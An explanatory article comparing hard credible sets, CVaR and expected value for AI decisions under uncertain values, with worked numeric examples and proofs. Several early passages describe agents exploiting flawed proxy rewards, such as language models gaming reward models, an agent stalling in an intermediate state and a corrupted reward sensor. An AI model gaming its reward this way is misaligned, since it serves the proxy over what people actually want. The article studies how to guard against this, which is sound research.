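# Hard credible sets versus soft reweighting in worst-case decisions under uncertain values

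## Choosing an option when the right values are uncertain

Decision-making under value uncertainty means choosing among options without knowing which standard of value is right. Most of decision theory deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a bridge will hold. Uncertainty about values can remain even when all the facts are known. For example, a planner may know exactly how a new road will affect journey times and a wetland, but not know how much the wetland matters.

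This problem arises in artificial intelligence, where engineers often train an agent by giving it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or piece of behaviour, and letting it search for behaviour that scores highly. Nobody can specify everything people care about, so the reward function is a proxy, an approximation to true value. An agent designed to account for this would consider several value hypotheses, each a possible version of the true value function that gives every option a score. It would assign a probability to each hypothesis, and its probabilities given the evidence so far would form its posterior.

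An agent can turn a posterior into a choice in more than one way. It can take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the option's scores under each hypothesis, each multiplied by that hypothesis's probability. Or it can guard against the bad cases with a hard or soft rule. A hard rule keeps only a set of credible hypotheses and takes the option whose lowest score within that set is highest. A soft rule keeps every hypothesis but gives the unfavourable ones more weight than their probabilities alone would, up to a limit.

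### What goes wrong with a single estimate

Developers still usually train language models by fitting one reward function and optimizing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. The objective usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of giving better answers.

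A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how that happens. A generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and a true quality of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its proxy score. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The proxy looks informative on ordinary output because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. An agent that takes one output at random gets an average true quality of 0.74. If it draws five and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84. If it draws a hundred and selects with the same proxy, the average falls to 0.47, because it will probably draw the rare output and keep it.

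Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one whose error happened to be positive. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The agent's choice does no harm in this case because the options are equally good. Serious harm requires large errors on bad options, and Stuart Russell, quoted in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, gives a reason to expect them: a system whose objective leaves out some variables will often push those variables to extremes, and people may care about one of them.

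Even a small error in the proxy can lead an agent to the worst available outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states: a waiting state that gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave, an intermediate state that gives −1 per step, and a goal that gives a large reward M but leads straight back to the waiting state. People value the intermediate state only as the way to the goal. The proxy is correct except that it credits the intermediate state with M/20. If the wait is long enough, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest available. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on people's choices climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled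 at the top.

Some imperfect proxies are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates true reward by the same constant everywhere still ranks all the options correctly, so no amount of search under it does harm. The danger depends on whether a proxy's errors fall on the options that search tends to select.

### Why a worst case needs limits

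A robot can treat the proxy as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than relying on it completely. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) imagines a designer, Alice, who writes a robot's reward function while thinking only of dirt, grass and a target to reach. Her training maps contain no lava, so any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. A robot that knows this ends up with a posterior that covers many different scores for lava. In simulated maps with lava, the robot drew a sample of hypotheses from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. It largely kept off the lava, while a robot that took Alice's function literally often drove across it. The paper acknowledges that a robot planning this way would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

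That worst case covered a limited sample. A worst-case rule that considers every conceivable hypothesis cannot rank the options, because each option gets the lowest possible score under some hypothesis, so they all have the same worst case.

Looking at regret, the shortfall from what an agent who knew the true function would have achieved, does not help much. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for the case where the true reward function R can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the observed reward can misreport it in any way. The function 1 − R is then also possible, and some pattern of misreporting makes R and 1 − R yield identical observations, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Let G be the total reward the agent collects over t steps if R is true, and let M and m be the most and the least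 any policy could collect. The agent's regret under R is M − G. Under 1 − R, it collects t − G and the best policy collects t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so the larger is at least half of that sum. Choosing the R for which M − m is greatest shows that no policy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. For example, a household robot whose sensor reports maximum reward in the shower may suspect that reading, but if it bakes cakes instead, it has exactly as much reason to suspect the cake reading.

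The set of hypotheses need not be complete for this to bite. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case with two states and two hypotheses, each of which rewards time spent in one of the states. The agent can do no better than alternate, and it forgoes half of the attainable value under both. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* considers an agent that acts only if no hypothesis in its set scores the result below shutdown. If the set contains some function v and also −v, the agent may be unable to do anything except shut down. (For an agent meant to have little impact, the essay counts that as tolerable.)

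The agent also cannot rely on observation to rule out the awkward hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it. Someone who pursues R competently behaves the same way as someone who pursues −R with perfect incompetence. Favouring simpler explanations does not help to distinguish them, because the two explanations are about equally complex. The agent therefore needs assumptions that do not come from observing people, and a usable worst case depends on some prior judgement about which hypotheses to include or how much weight to give them.

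### One decision, three verdicts

Suppose an agent has three options, and such judgements and the evidence have left it with five value hypotheses, H1 to H5.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Bold | 100 | 80 | 20 | −50 | −1000 |
| Moderate | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | −100 |
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Cautious pays 10 under every hypothesis by stipulation. This is generous to it, since some conceivable sixth hypothesis would score Cautious terribly as well.

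The *AISC team report* calls maximizing expected value optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs. Bold has the highest expected value, at 60 + 20 + 2.2 − 1.5 − 10 = 70.7. Moderate has 36 + 12.5 + 4.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 52.8, and Cautious has 10. The possible loss of 1000 lowers Bold's total by only 10 because its probability is 0.01.

A credible set is a hard set chosen to hold a stated share of the posterior, usually by taking the most probable hypotheses first. For a 95% share, the set is {H1, H2, H3}, because H1 and H2 together hold only 0.85 and H3 brings the total to 0.96. Within this set, the lowest score is 20 for Bold, 40 for Moderate and 10 for Cautious, so the agent chooses Moderate. The scores under H4 and H5 do not affect the choice. If the agent had taken the worst case over all five hypotheses, the lowest scores would have been −1000, −100 and 10, and it would have chosen Cautious.

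Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average value of an option over the worst part of the posterior, here the worst 5%. (An equivalent definition, which *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives, has an adversary raise probabilities by a factor of at most 20.) Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, brought CVaR to uncertain reward functions because they found planning for the average too reckless in dangerous settings and planning for the full worst case too timid. To compute it, start from the option's lowest score and work upwards until the probabilities reach 0.05. For both Bold and Moderate that takes in all of H5 (0.01), all of H4 (0.03), and 0.01 of the 0.11 that belongs to H3:

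$$\text{Bold: } \frac{0.01(-1000) + 0.03(-50) + 0.01(20)}{0.05} = \frac{-11.3}{0.05} = -226$$

$$\text{Moderate: } \frac{0.01(-100) + 0.03(30) + 0.01(40)}{0.05} = \frac{0.3}{0.05} = 6$$

Cautious gets 10 and wins, but this result depends on counting only part of H3. A common shortcut averages over all outcomes at or below the 5% point, but Brown and colleagues warn that it is valid only for continuous distributions. Here the shortcut would include all of H3, giving Bold −62 and Moderate about 28.7, so Moderate would win.

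### The assumption of a shared scale

All three verdicts depend on the strong assumption that scores under different hypotheses share one scale, so that a point under H1 is worth as much as a point under H5 and zero means the same thing under both. Multiplying every score under H5 by ten doesn't change how H5 ranks the options, but it changes the expected values to −19.3 for Bold, 43.8 for Moderate and 10.9 for Cautious, so Moderate replaces Bold as the option with the highest expected value.

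The choice of zero point affects the ranking of options only under the cautious rules. Adding 100 to every score under H3 raises each expected value by 11, so their order doesn't change. But in the credible set, the same change raises Bold's minimum to 80 and Moderate's to 50, so Bold wins. CVaR is just as sensitive to such shifts. Adding 1000 to every score under H5 puts Moderate first with 34, ahead of Cautious with 10 and Bold with −26.

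Comparisons between pairs of answers reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note. They don't determine where zero lies, so whoever fits the model has to choose a normalization. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced this problem with their lava robot and tried three reference points. Setting zero at the average behaviour in the training maps worked best, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* sets zero at what would happen if the agent shut down. Both conventions fix the zero point, but the size of the unit requires a further assumption.

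Even if we grant the scale, we still need an argument for including H3 in the credible set, with a probability of 0.11, and excluding H4, with 0.03, or for drawing a line at all. H5 has a probability of only 0.01. It has no effect under the credible set, but it lowers Bold's expected value by 10 points and accounts for 200 of the 226 points by which Bold's CVaR falls below zero, so the rules differ enormously in how much an improbable hypothesis can affect the result. The example also has only three options. A stronger search would find others, quite possibly including some that beat Bold under H1 but do even worse than Bold under a very improbable hypothesis, so a rule that chooses sensibly among three options may not do so among millions.

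## How both rules become a worst case over distributions

Under both the credible set and CVaR, an imagined adversary looks at an option and picks the probability distribution over the value hypotheses that gives it the lowest average score. The agent rates the option by that score. The rules differ only in which distributions the adversary may pick, which is why, in the example, H5 had no influence on the choice under the credible set but decided it under CVaR.

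Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses. Hypothesis i has posterior probability p_i > 0, and the option scores x_i under it. X is the option's uncertain value, which equals x_i with probability p_i, and E is the average over the posterior.

### Three formulas for CVaR

The tail average has to allow for a boundary that falls inside a hypothesis, as it did inside H3. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that covers every case. (They measure losses, so their signs are reversed, and Expected Shortfall is their name for the same quantity.) If v is the option's VaR, then

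$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\sum_{i:\,x_i\le v}p_i x_i\;-\;v\,\big(P(X\le v)-\alpha\big)\Big)$$

The sum includes every hypothesis that scores the option at v or below, and the second term subtracts the part of the boundary hypothesis that lies outside the tail. For Moderate, v is 40, because it scores at least 40 with probability 0.96 but at least 50 with probability only 0.85. The sum is −1 + 0.9 + 4.4 = 4.3. The excess probability is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the second term subtracts 0.10 × 40 = 4. Dividing the remaining 0.3 by 0.05 gives 6.

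*Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this step as splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR, and presents CVaR as a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of all strictly worse outcomes. Moderate's mean under H4 and H5 alone is −2.5, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = 6, as before.

An agent with too many hypotheses to list can estimate the tail average by sampling. Acerbi and Tasche prove that if the agent draws hypotheses independently from the posterior and averages the worst fraction α of the draws, the result converges to CVaR. An estimate of VaR from the same draws may not converge. For example, Bold scores −50 or less with probability 0.04, and its next score up is 20, so at a tail level of exactly 4% the VaR estimate keeps switching between −50 and 20 however many draws the agent makes.

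A second formula turns CVaR into a search for the best target. Ang, Sun and Yao, in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with popularizing it. In terms of value,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{\sigma}\Big\{\sigma-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(\sigma-X)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where (σ − X)⁺ is the shortfall below the target σ, or zero if there is none. The option earns its target, less a penalty of 1/α points for each point of expected shortfall. With a target of 30, Moderate falls short only under H5, by 130, so the expected shortfall is 1.3, the penalty is 26 and the result is 4. A target of 40 gives 40 − 34 = 6, and a target of 50 gives 50 − 64 = −14.

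The best target σ is the VaR. Raising σ by one point adds one point and subtracts P(X < σ)/α, so it helps until the probability of falling short passes α. Between 30 and 40 that probability is 0.04, so each extra point gives a net gain of 0.2. Between 40 and 50 it is 0.15, so each extra point gives a net loss of 2.

This form is useful for computation because the agent can search for the best option and the best target in one maximization. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, linear programming then makes many large calculations practical.

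The third formula brings in the adversary, who replaces the posterior with new weights q_i:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{q}\sum_i q_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\;\sum_i q_i=1$$

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states the finite case this way, with losses in place of values. The adversary can choose any weights that add up to 1 and satisfy the density cap, which limits each hypothesis's weight to at most 1/α times its posterior probability.

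### Why the three agree

The adversary tries to put as much weight as possible on bad scores, so the natural plan is greedy. The adversary goes through the hypotheses from the one that scores the option worst to the one that scores it best, giving each as much weight as its cap allows until the total reaches 1. If this happens at hypothesis k, every hypothesis ranked worse than k is at its cap, and every one ranked better has weight zero.

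No other permitted distribution does more damage. Let q be the greedy weights and r any other permitted weights. Both add up to 1, so subtracting x_k from every score does not affect the difference between them:

$$\sum_i r_i x_i-\sum_i q_i x_i=\sum_i (r_i-q_i)(x_i-x_k)$$

For a hypothesis ranked worse than k, q_i is already at the cap, so r_i cannot exceed it, and x_i is at most x_k. Neither factor is positive, so their product is at least zero. For a hypothesis ranked better than k, q_i is zero and x_i is at least x_k, so the product is again at least zero. The term for k is zero. The sum is therefore at least zero, so the option scores at least as high under r as under q.

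The greedy weights also reproduce the tail average. Multiplying them by α gives p_i for each hypothesis below the boundary and, for k, the part of p_k that brings the total to α. These are the amounts that the hypotheses contribute to the worst α of posterior probability.

Against Moderate, the caps at 5% are 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for H5, 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for H4 and 0.11/0.05 = 2.2 for H3. The adversary puts 0.2 on H5 and 0.6 on H4, has 0.2 left, and puts that on H3:

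$$0.2(-100)+0.6(30)+0.2(40)=-20+18+8=6$$

The hypotheses rank in the same order for Bold, so the adversary chooses the same weights and Bold gets −200 − 30 + 4 = −226. The weights match only by coincidence, because the adversary chooses them after seeing the option. If an option did worst under H1, the adversary would put all its weight on H1.

The target formula remains. Ang and colleagues connect it to the adversary with two inequalities, which hold for any target σ and any permitted weights q:

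$$\sum_i q_i x_i\;\ge\;\sigma-\sum_i q_i(\sigma-x_i)^+\;\ge\;\sigma-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i(\sigma-x_i)^+$$

The left-hand inequality holds because dropping any surplus above the target cannot raise the average, and the right-hand one follows from the cap. So no adversary can push the average below the value of any target. When σ is x_k and q is greedy, both inequalities become equalities, because the greedy adversary puts no weight on scores above x_k and the full cap on every score below it. The lowest average therefore equals the highest target value.

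### The hard rule in the same form

A hard rule needs only a different constraint. Let C be the set of hypotheses that the agent keeps. The adversary may now choose any distribution at all on C, but must give zero weight to everything outside it:

$$\min_{i\in C}x_i=\min_q\sum_i q_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i=0\text{ outside }C,\;\; q_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i q_i=1$$

The two sides are equal because an average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it, and the adversary can reach that score by putting all the weight on the lowest-scoring hypothesis.

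For the 95% credible set and CVaR at 5%, the limits in the running example are as follows.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Most weight allowed under the credible set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most weight allowed under CVaR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Adversary's choice against Moderate under CVaR | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

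The credible set restricts the support, the hypotheses that can have any weight. Once a hypothesis is in the set, its posterior probability no longer matters, so the adversary can treat H3 as certain even though the agent gives it a probability of only 0.11. CVaR keeps every hypothesis but caps the density, so a hypothesis can have at most 20 times its posterior probability. This limits the weight of improbable hypotheses, but H3 can still become certain because 20 × 0.11 is more than 1.

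In operations research, the hard form is called robust optimization, and the general form, a worst case over a set of distributions, is called distributionally robust optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents the general form partly as a response to the complaint that the hard form can be too conservative because it treats every member of its set alike and considers only the worst. That complaint is about how the hard form treats members of its set. CVaR at 5% is still the more conservative rule in the table, because its adversary can do everything the credible set's adversary can do, and more.

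How conservative CVaR is depends on α. At α = 1, each cap equals the posterior probability. Since the weights must add up to 1, the adversary must use the posterior unchanged, and CVaR is the expected value. When α is no larger than the smallest posterior probability, every cap is at least 1, so the adversary can put all the weight on the worst hypothesis. In the example this happens at α = 0.01. Between these extremes, lowering α raises every cap, so CVaR falls or stays the same. Bold has the highest CVaR when α is above about 0.55, Moderate when it is between about 0.057 and 0.55, and Cautious when it is lower. Cautious won narrowly at the 5% level because 0.05 is just below the last switch.

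The agent can also take a weighted average of the expected value and CVaR. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that this average is itself a worst case over distributions, where each hypothesis's probability has a lower bound as well as an upper bound. With equal weights, the adversary must leave each hypothesis at least half its posterior probability. Moderate then gets 29.4 and Bold about −77.7, so Moderate now beats Cautious.

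The scores in the example are already averages over any uncertainty about facts. An agent could instead apply CVaR to the final result, with chance included. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent that is unsure how its environment behaves, and proves that a single cap then covers both that uncertainty and chance. At 5%, the product of the adversary's factors can't exceed 20, so it could make a bad hypothesis four times as probable and, under that hypothesis, a bad run of events five times as probable.

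### Where value-at-risk fits in

VaR gives a common yardstick for a credible set and CVaR. By definition it is the highest score that an option reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − α. It is also the best minimum that anyone could get from a hard set of that size by choosing the set after seeing the option:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{S:\,P(S)\ge 1-\alpha}\;\min_{i\in S}x_i$$

To see why, let S be the set of hypotheses under which the option scores at least its VaR. S has probability at least 1 − α, and the option's minimum score on S is at least the VaR. No set with probability at least 1 − α can give a minimum above the VaR, because if the option scores at least m throughout such a set, it scores at least m with probability at least 1 − α, so m cannot exceed the VaR.

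A credible set is fixed before the agent looks at any option, so its minimum is at most the VaR. CVaR is also at most the VaR, because the greedy adversary never puts weight on a score above it. The credible set's minimum can be either above or below CVaR. Suppose there are a hundred hypotheses, each with probability 0.01, and a credible set keeps ninety-five of them, breaking ties arbitrarily. An option scores 0 under one hypothesis and 100 under all the others. Its VaR is 100 and its CVaR is (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 100)/0.05 = 80. The set's minimum is 0 if the set includes the bad hypothesis and 100 if it doesn't. CVaR is 80 whichever hypothesis is the bad one, since all are equally probable.

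CVaR cannot exceed the credible set's minimum in the special case where every hypothesis in the set has a posterior probability of at least α, because the CVaR adversary can then put all its weight on any one of them. The example meets this condition, since H1, H2 and H3 each have more than 0.05. Any set with 95% of the posterior must also include all three, so the credible set's minimum in the example equals the VaR for every possible option. An agent with many fine-grained hypotheses will usually have no such guarantee.

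CVaR and VaR are connected more closely than by an inequality. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

With finitely many hypotheses, VaR is a step function of the level u. It starts at the worst score, stays there until u reaches that hypothesis's probability, then steps up to the next worst score, and so on. Moderate's VaR is −100 for levels up to 0.01, 30 from there to 0.04, and 40 from there to 0.15. The area under these steps up to 0.05 is −1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.3, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of 6. CVaR can therefore be read as an average of hard rules, one for each share of the posterior between 1 − α and 1, each using the set most favourable to the option.

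Because CVaR averages over the tail, it changes continuously with the tail level, while VaR can jump, as Acerbi and Tasche point out. The minimum over a credible set can jump too. Raising the required share from 96% to 96.1% adds H4 to the set and lowers Bold's minimum from 20 to −50, while the matching change in α lowers its CVaR only from −287.5 to about −293.6. CVaR can still change steeply, though. Going from a 5% tail to a 3% tail lowers Bold's CVaR by 141 points.

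### Coherent risk measures

CVaR and the hard rule both belong to a well-studied family. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. They had financial losses in mind. Translated into values, a rule V that turns an option's scores into a single number is coherent if:

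- V(X) is at least V(Y) whenever X scores at least as high as Y under every hypothesis;
- adding the same constant to a score under every hypothesis adds that constant to V;
- multiplying all the scores by a positive number multiplies V by that number;
- V(X + Y) is at least V(X) + V(Y), where X + Y is the result of doing both things when their scores simply add.

The last property rewards diversification, and VaR lacks it. Acerbi and Tasche demonstrate this with two risky bonds that never default together. For a similar case with values, suppose that two actions each lose 100 under a different hypothesis with probability 0.03, and nothing otherwise. At the 5% level, each action has a VaR of 0, but doing both loses 100 with probability 0.06, so the pair has a VaR of −100. An agent that approved actions one at a time by their VaR could thus accept both, even though it would have refused the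 combination. The CVaR is −60 for each action and −100 for the pair, which is above the sum of −120, as coherence requires.

Any worst case over a fixed set of distributions has all four properties. The first three are immediate. The last holds because an adversary facing two actions together must use one distribution against both, but could choose the most damaging distribution for each if it faced them separately. Combining the actions therefore never leaves the agent worse off.

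Conversely, every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some set of distributions, given a technical continuity condition that always holds when there are finitely many hypotheses. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this result to Artzner, Delbaen and their co-authors. Ang and colleagues add that only one such set is closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. For the expected value, the set contains only the posterior. For the full worst case it contains all distributions, and for CVaR it contains those within the density cap. The minimum over a credible set is also coherent, and its set contains all distributions on the credible set. VaR is not coherent because its set changes from option to option.

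Coherence does not solve the problem of a shared scale. The second property covers adding the same constant under every hypothesis, but adding 1000 under H5 alone changed the choice under CVaR.

The family contains many other rules. Ang and colleagues describe one that splits the possibilities into groups, takes the worst case within each, and averages the results by the groups' probabilities. If H1 and H2 form one group and the remaining hypotheses another, Moderate gets 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (−100) = 27.5 and Bold gets 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × (−1000) = −82. The posterior sets each group's total weight, and the adversary chooses how to spread that weight within the group. This rule could suit an agent that trusts its probabilities for broad kinds of value but distrusts those for finer ones.

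Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, make a similar division in a problem where the uncertainty is about facts. They have a posterior over the centre and shape of an unknown distribution but not over how heavy its tails are. They take the worst case over the tails for each centre and shape, then apply a risk measure such as CVaR to these worst cases under the posterior. In tests that included portfolio selection, this did substantially better than optimizing against the sample or using an ordinary distributionally robust method.

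Some soft rules are not coherent. An example is a rule that penalizes the adversary for departing from the posterior, such as with a penalty based on relative entropy, instead of imposing a fixed cap. Doubling every score then makes the penalty smaller relative to the scores, so the third property fails.

### From distributions back to sets

Just as the hard rule can be written as a worst case over distributions, CVaR can be written as a hard rule when value is linear in some unknown weights. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Linear Optimization* (Bertsimas and Brown, 2009) shows that for such problems a coherent risk measure, together with the possible values of the unknown weights, is equivalent to an explicit hard set of weights.

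The mechanism is short. Suppose that an option a has measurable features φ(a), such as hours saved and hectares lost, and that its value under hypothesis i is the sum of those features multiplied by the weights w_i. Then for any distribution q,

$$\sum_i q_i\,\big(w_i\cdot\varphi(a)\big)=\Big(\sum_i q_i w_i\Big)\cdot\varphi(a)$$

Averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring once with the averaged weights. So the adversary can equivalently choose a weight vector from the set of averages that the permitted distributions can produce, instead of choosing a distribution. That set is convex, and the agent's problem is now an ordinary hard worst case over it.

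For the planner with a road and a wetland, suppose that value is the hours saved minus w points for each hectare of wetland lost. The five hypotheses set w at 1, 2, 4, 10 and 50, with the same posterior as before. Under CVaR, the highest average w the adversary can reach is 0.2 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8. The lowest is 1, with all the weight on H1, which the adversary would choose against a plan that restored wetland. Each rule therefore amounts to taking the worst case over a range of average w.

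| Rule | Range of w | Score of a road that saves 100 hours and destroys 10 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2.34 only | 76.6 |
| 95% credible set | 1 to 4 | 60 |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 to 16.8 | −68 |
| Full worst case | 1 to 50 | −400 |

With two unknown weights, the ranges become regions of a plane, and for CVaR with finitely many hypotheses the region is a polygon. Bertsimas and Brown find that all distortion risk measures, in which a score's weight depends on its rank, give flat-sided sets like this. They also show that if the probabilities are rational, as they are when an agent works from a finite sample, a finite number of CVaR measures generates the entire class.

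Linearity keeps the averaged hypothesis within the original family. A w of 16.8 is a valid value for wetland, although none of the five hypotheses uses it. Without linearity, if the value functions share a scale, the agent can still average them and plan for the worst average, but that average may fall outside the original family.

In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Risk and robust optimization*, Brown describes the correspondence as one-to-one and stresses that a planner can therefore derive a hard set from an attitude to risk instead of inventing one. Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim go in the opposite direction in *Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets*, deriving risk measures from hard sets. Ang and colleagues think such results help to answer a common criticism of robust optimization, that its sets are arbitrary. The results answer it only in part, because the planner still has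 to defend the attitude to risk, including the choice of α.

The credible set and CVaR both plan for the worst member of a set, so an objection to worst-case planning itself is no reason to prefer one over the other. They differ in how they build that set from the posterior. In the wetland example, H5's price of 50 lies outside both ranges. The credible set excludes H5, while CVaR allows mixtures that give it up to a fifth of the weight. If that fifth went to H3 instead, the top of the CVaR range would fall from 16.8 to 7.6.

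## The case for admitting or excluding hypotheses outright

The credible set gives H5 no influence at all, however badly an option scores under it. In return, an agent that keeps the right hypotheses gets a guarantee that takes one line to prove. Write V_i(a) for the score of option a under hypothesis i, and let h be the true hypothesis. If h is in the kept set C, then

$$\min_{i\in C}V_i(a)\;\le\;V_h(a)\quad\text{for every option }a$$

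because the lowest score in a set cannot be higher than any particular score in it. The minimum that the agent reports for an option is therefore a floor on the option's true value.

In the running example, the floors are 20 for Bold, 40 for Moderate and 10 for Cautious. If H1, H2 or H3 is true, no option does worse than its floor. If H4 is true, Bold scores −50, so its floor of 20 was wrong. The agent's posterior probability that the truth lies outside the set is 0.04.

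### A floor under every option at once

The inequality holds for all options at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet, which makes it attractive for an agent that searches. A search for high estimates tends to find options whose estimates are too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. But if the truth is in C, no option's floor is too high, so the floor holds however the agent found the option it chose.

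Guarantees that hold for each option separately are weaker than guarantees that hold for all options at once. Suppose there are a hundred equally probable hypotheses and a hundred options, and each option scores −1000 under a different hypothesis and 100 under the other ninety-nine. At the 5% level, every option has a VaR of 100 and a CVaR of −120. Yet whichever hypothesis is true, one option scores −1000, well below both figures, and a search could select that option. (CVaR is a floor for all options if the true hypothesis has a posterior probability of at least α, but here each hypothesis has only 0.01.) A credible set of ninety-five hypotheses gives a worst case of −1000 for the ninety-five options whose bad case lies inside it and 100 for the other five. With probability 0.95, all hundred figures are correct floors. The agent will then choose one of the five options whose bad cases the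 set excludes, and run a 1% risk of scoring −1000.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's probabilities only through the choice of C. Suppose the agent mistakenly swapped the probabilities of H1 and H3, giving 0.11 to H1 and 0.60 to H3. Every floor would stay the same, but Bold's expected value would drop from 70.7 to 31.5, and Moderate, at 43, would overtake it.

### Maxmin expected utility

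Decision theorists have a separate argument for worst-case decisions that starts from preferences. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) asked how an agent must choose if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Under their uncertainty-aversion axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one.

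For example, suppose one option scores 100 under H1 and 0 under H2, and another scores 0 under H1 and 100 under H2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an average score of 50 under both hypotheses. If an agent has a single probability distribution over the hypotheses and is indifferent between the two options, it is also indifferent between either option and the coin toss. An agent that has no idea how to weigh H1 against H2 may well prefer the coin toss, because its average score doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

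Gilboa and Schmeidler also weakened the usual independence axiom, under which mixing two options with any third never changes which of the two the agent prefers. They required this only when the third option has the same value whatever is true. Together with routine conditions such as transitive preferences, these axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Their uncertainty was about the state of the world, but value hypotheses can replace states if their scores share a scale.

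This argument defends worst cases over distributions in general, and CVaR satisfies the axioms too. It supports a hard set only if the agent also holds that it has no basis at all for weighing the kept hypotheses against one another, so that every distribution over them is allowed. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing the set, which is derived from the agent's preferences and need not contain the truth. The guarantee is useful only if something else ensures that the set contains the truth.

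### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent for which they could prove such things. The agent acts in steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are world-models, which assign probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. Each world-model thus combines a theory of the facts with a value hypothesis, so two world-models can predict the same observations but different rewards.

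The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

- It keeps a credible set of the most probable world-models, which together hold more than a share β of the posterior. The designers choose β.
- For each policy, or complete plan of action, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any kept world-model. It selects the policy for which this figure, the pessimistic value, is highest.
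- It decides whether to follow that policy or let a mentor act instead. The mentor may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because a pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it may never collect the evidence that would make it less pessimistic. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the value X that the mentor would achieve. It defers if X is greater than its own pessimistic value Y plus a positive random number Z. For example, if X = 0.8, Y = 0.5 and Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever Y is zero.

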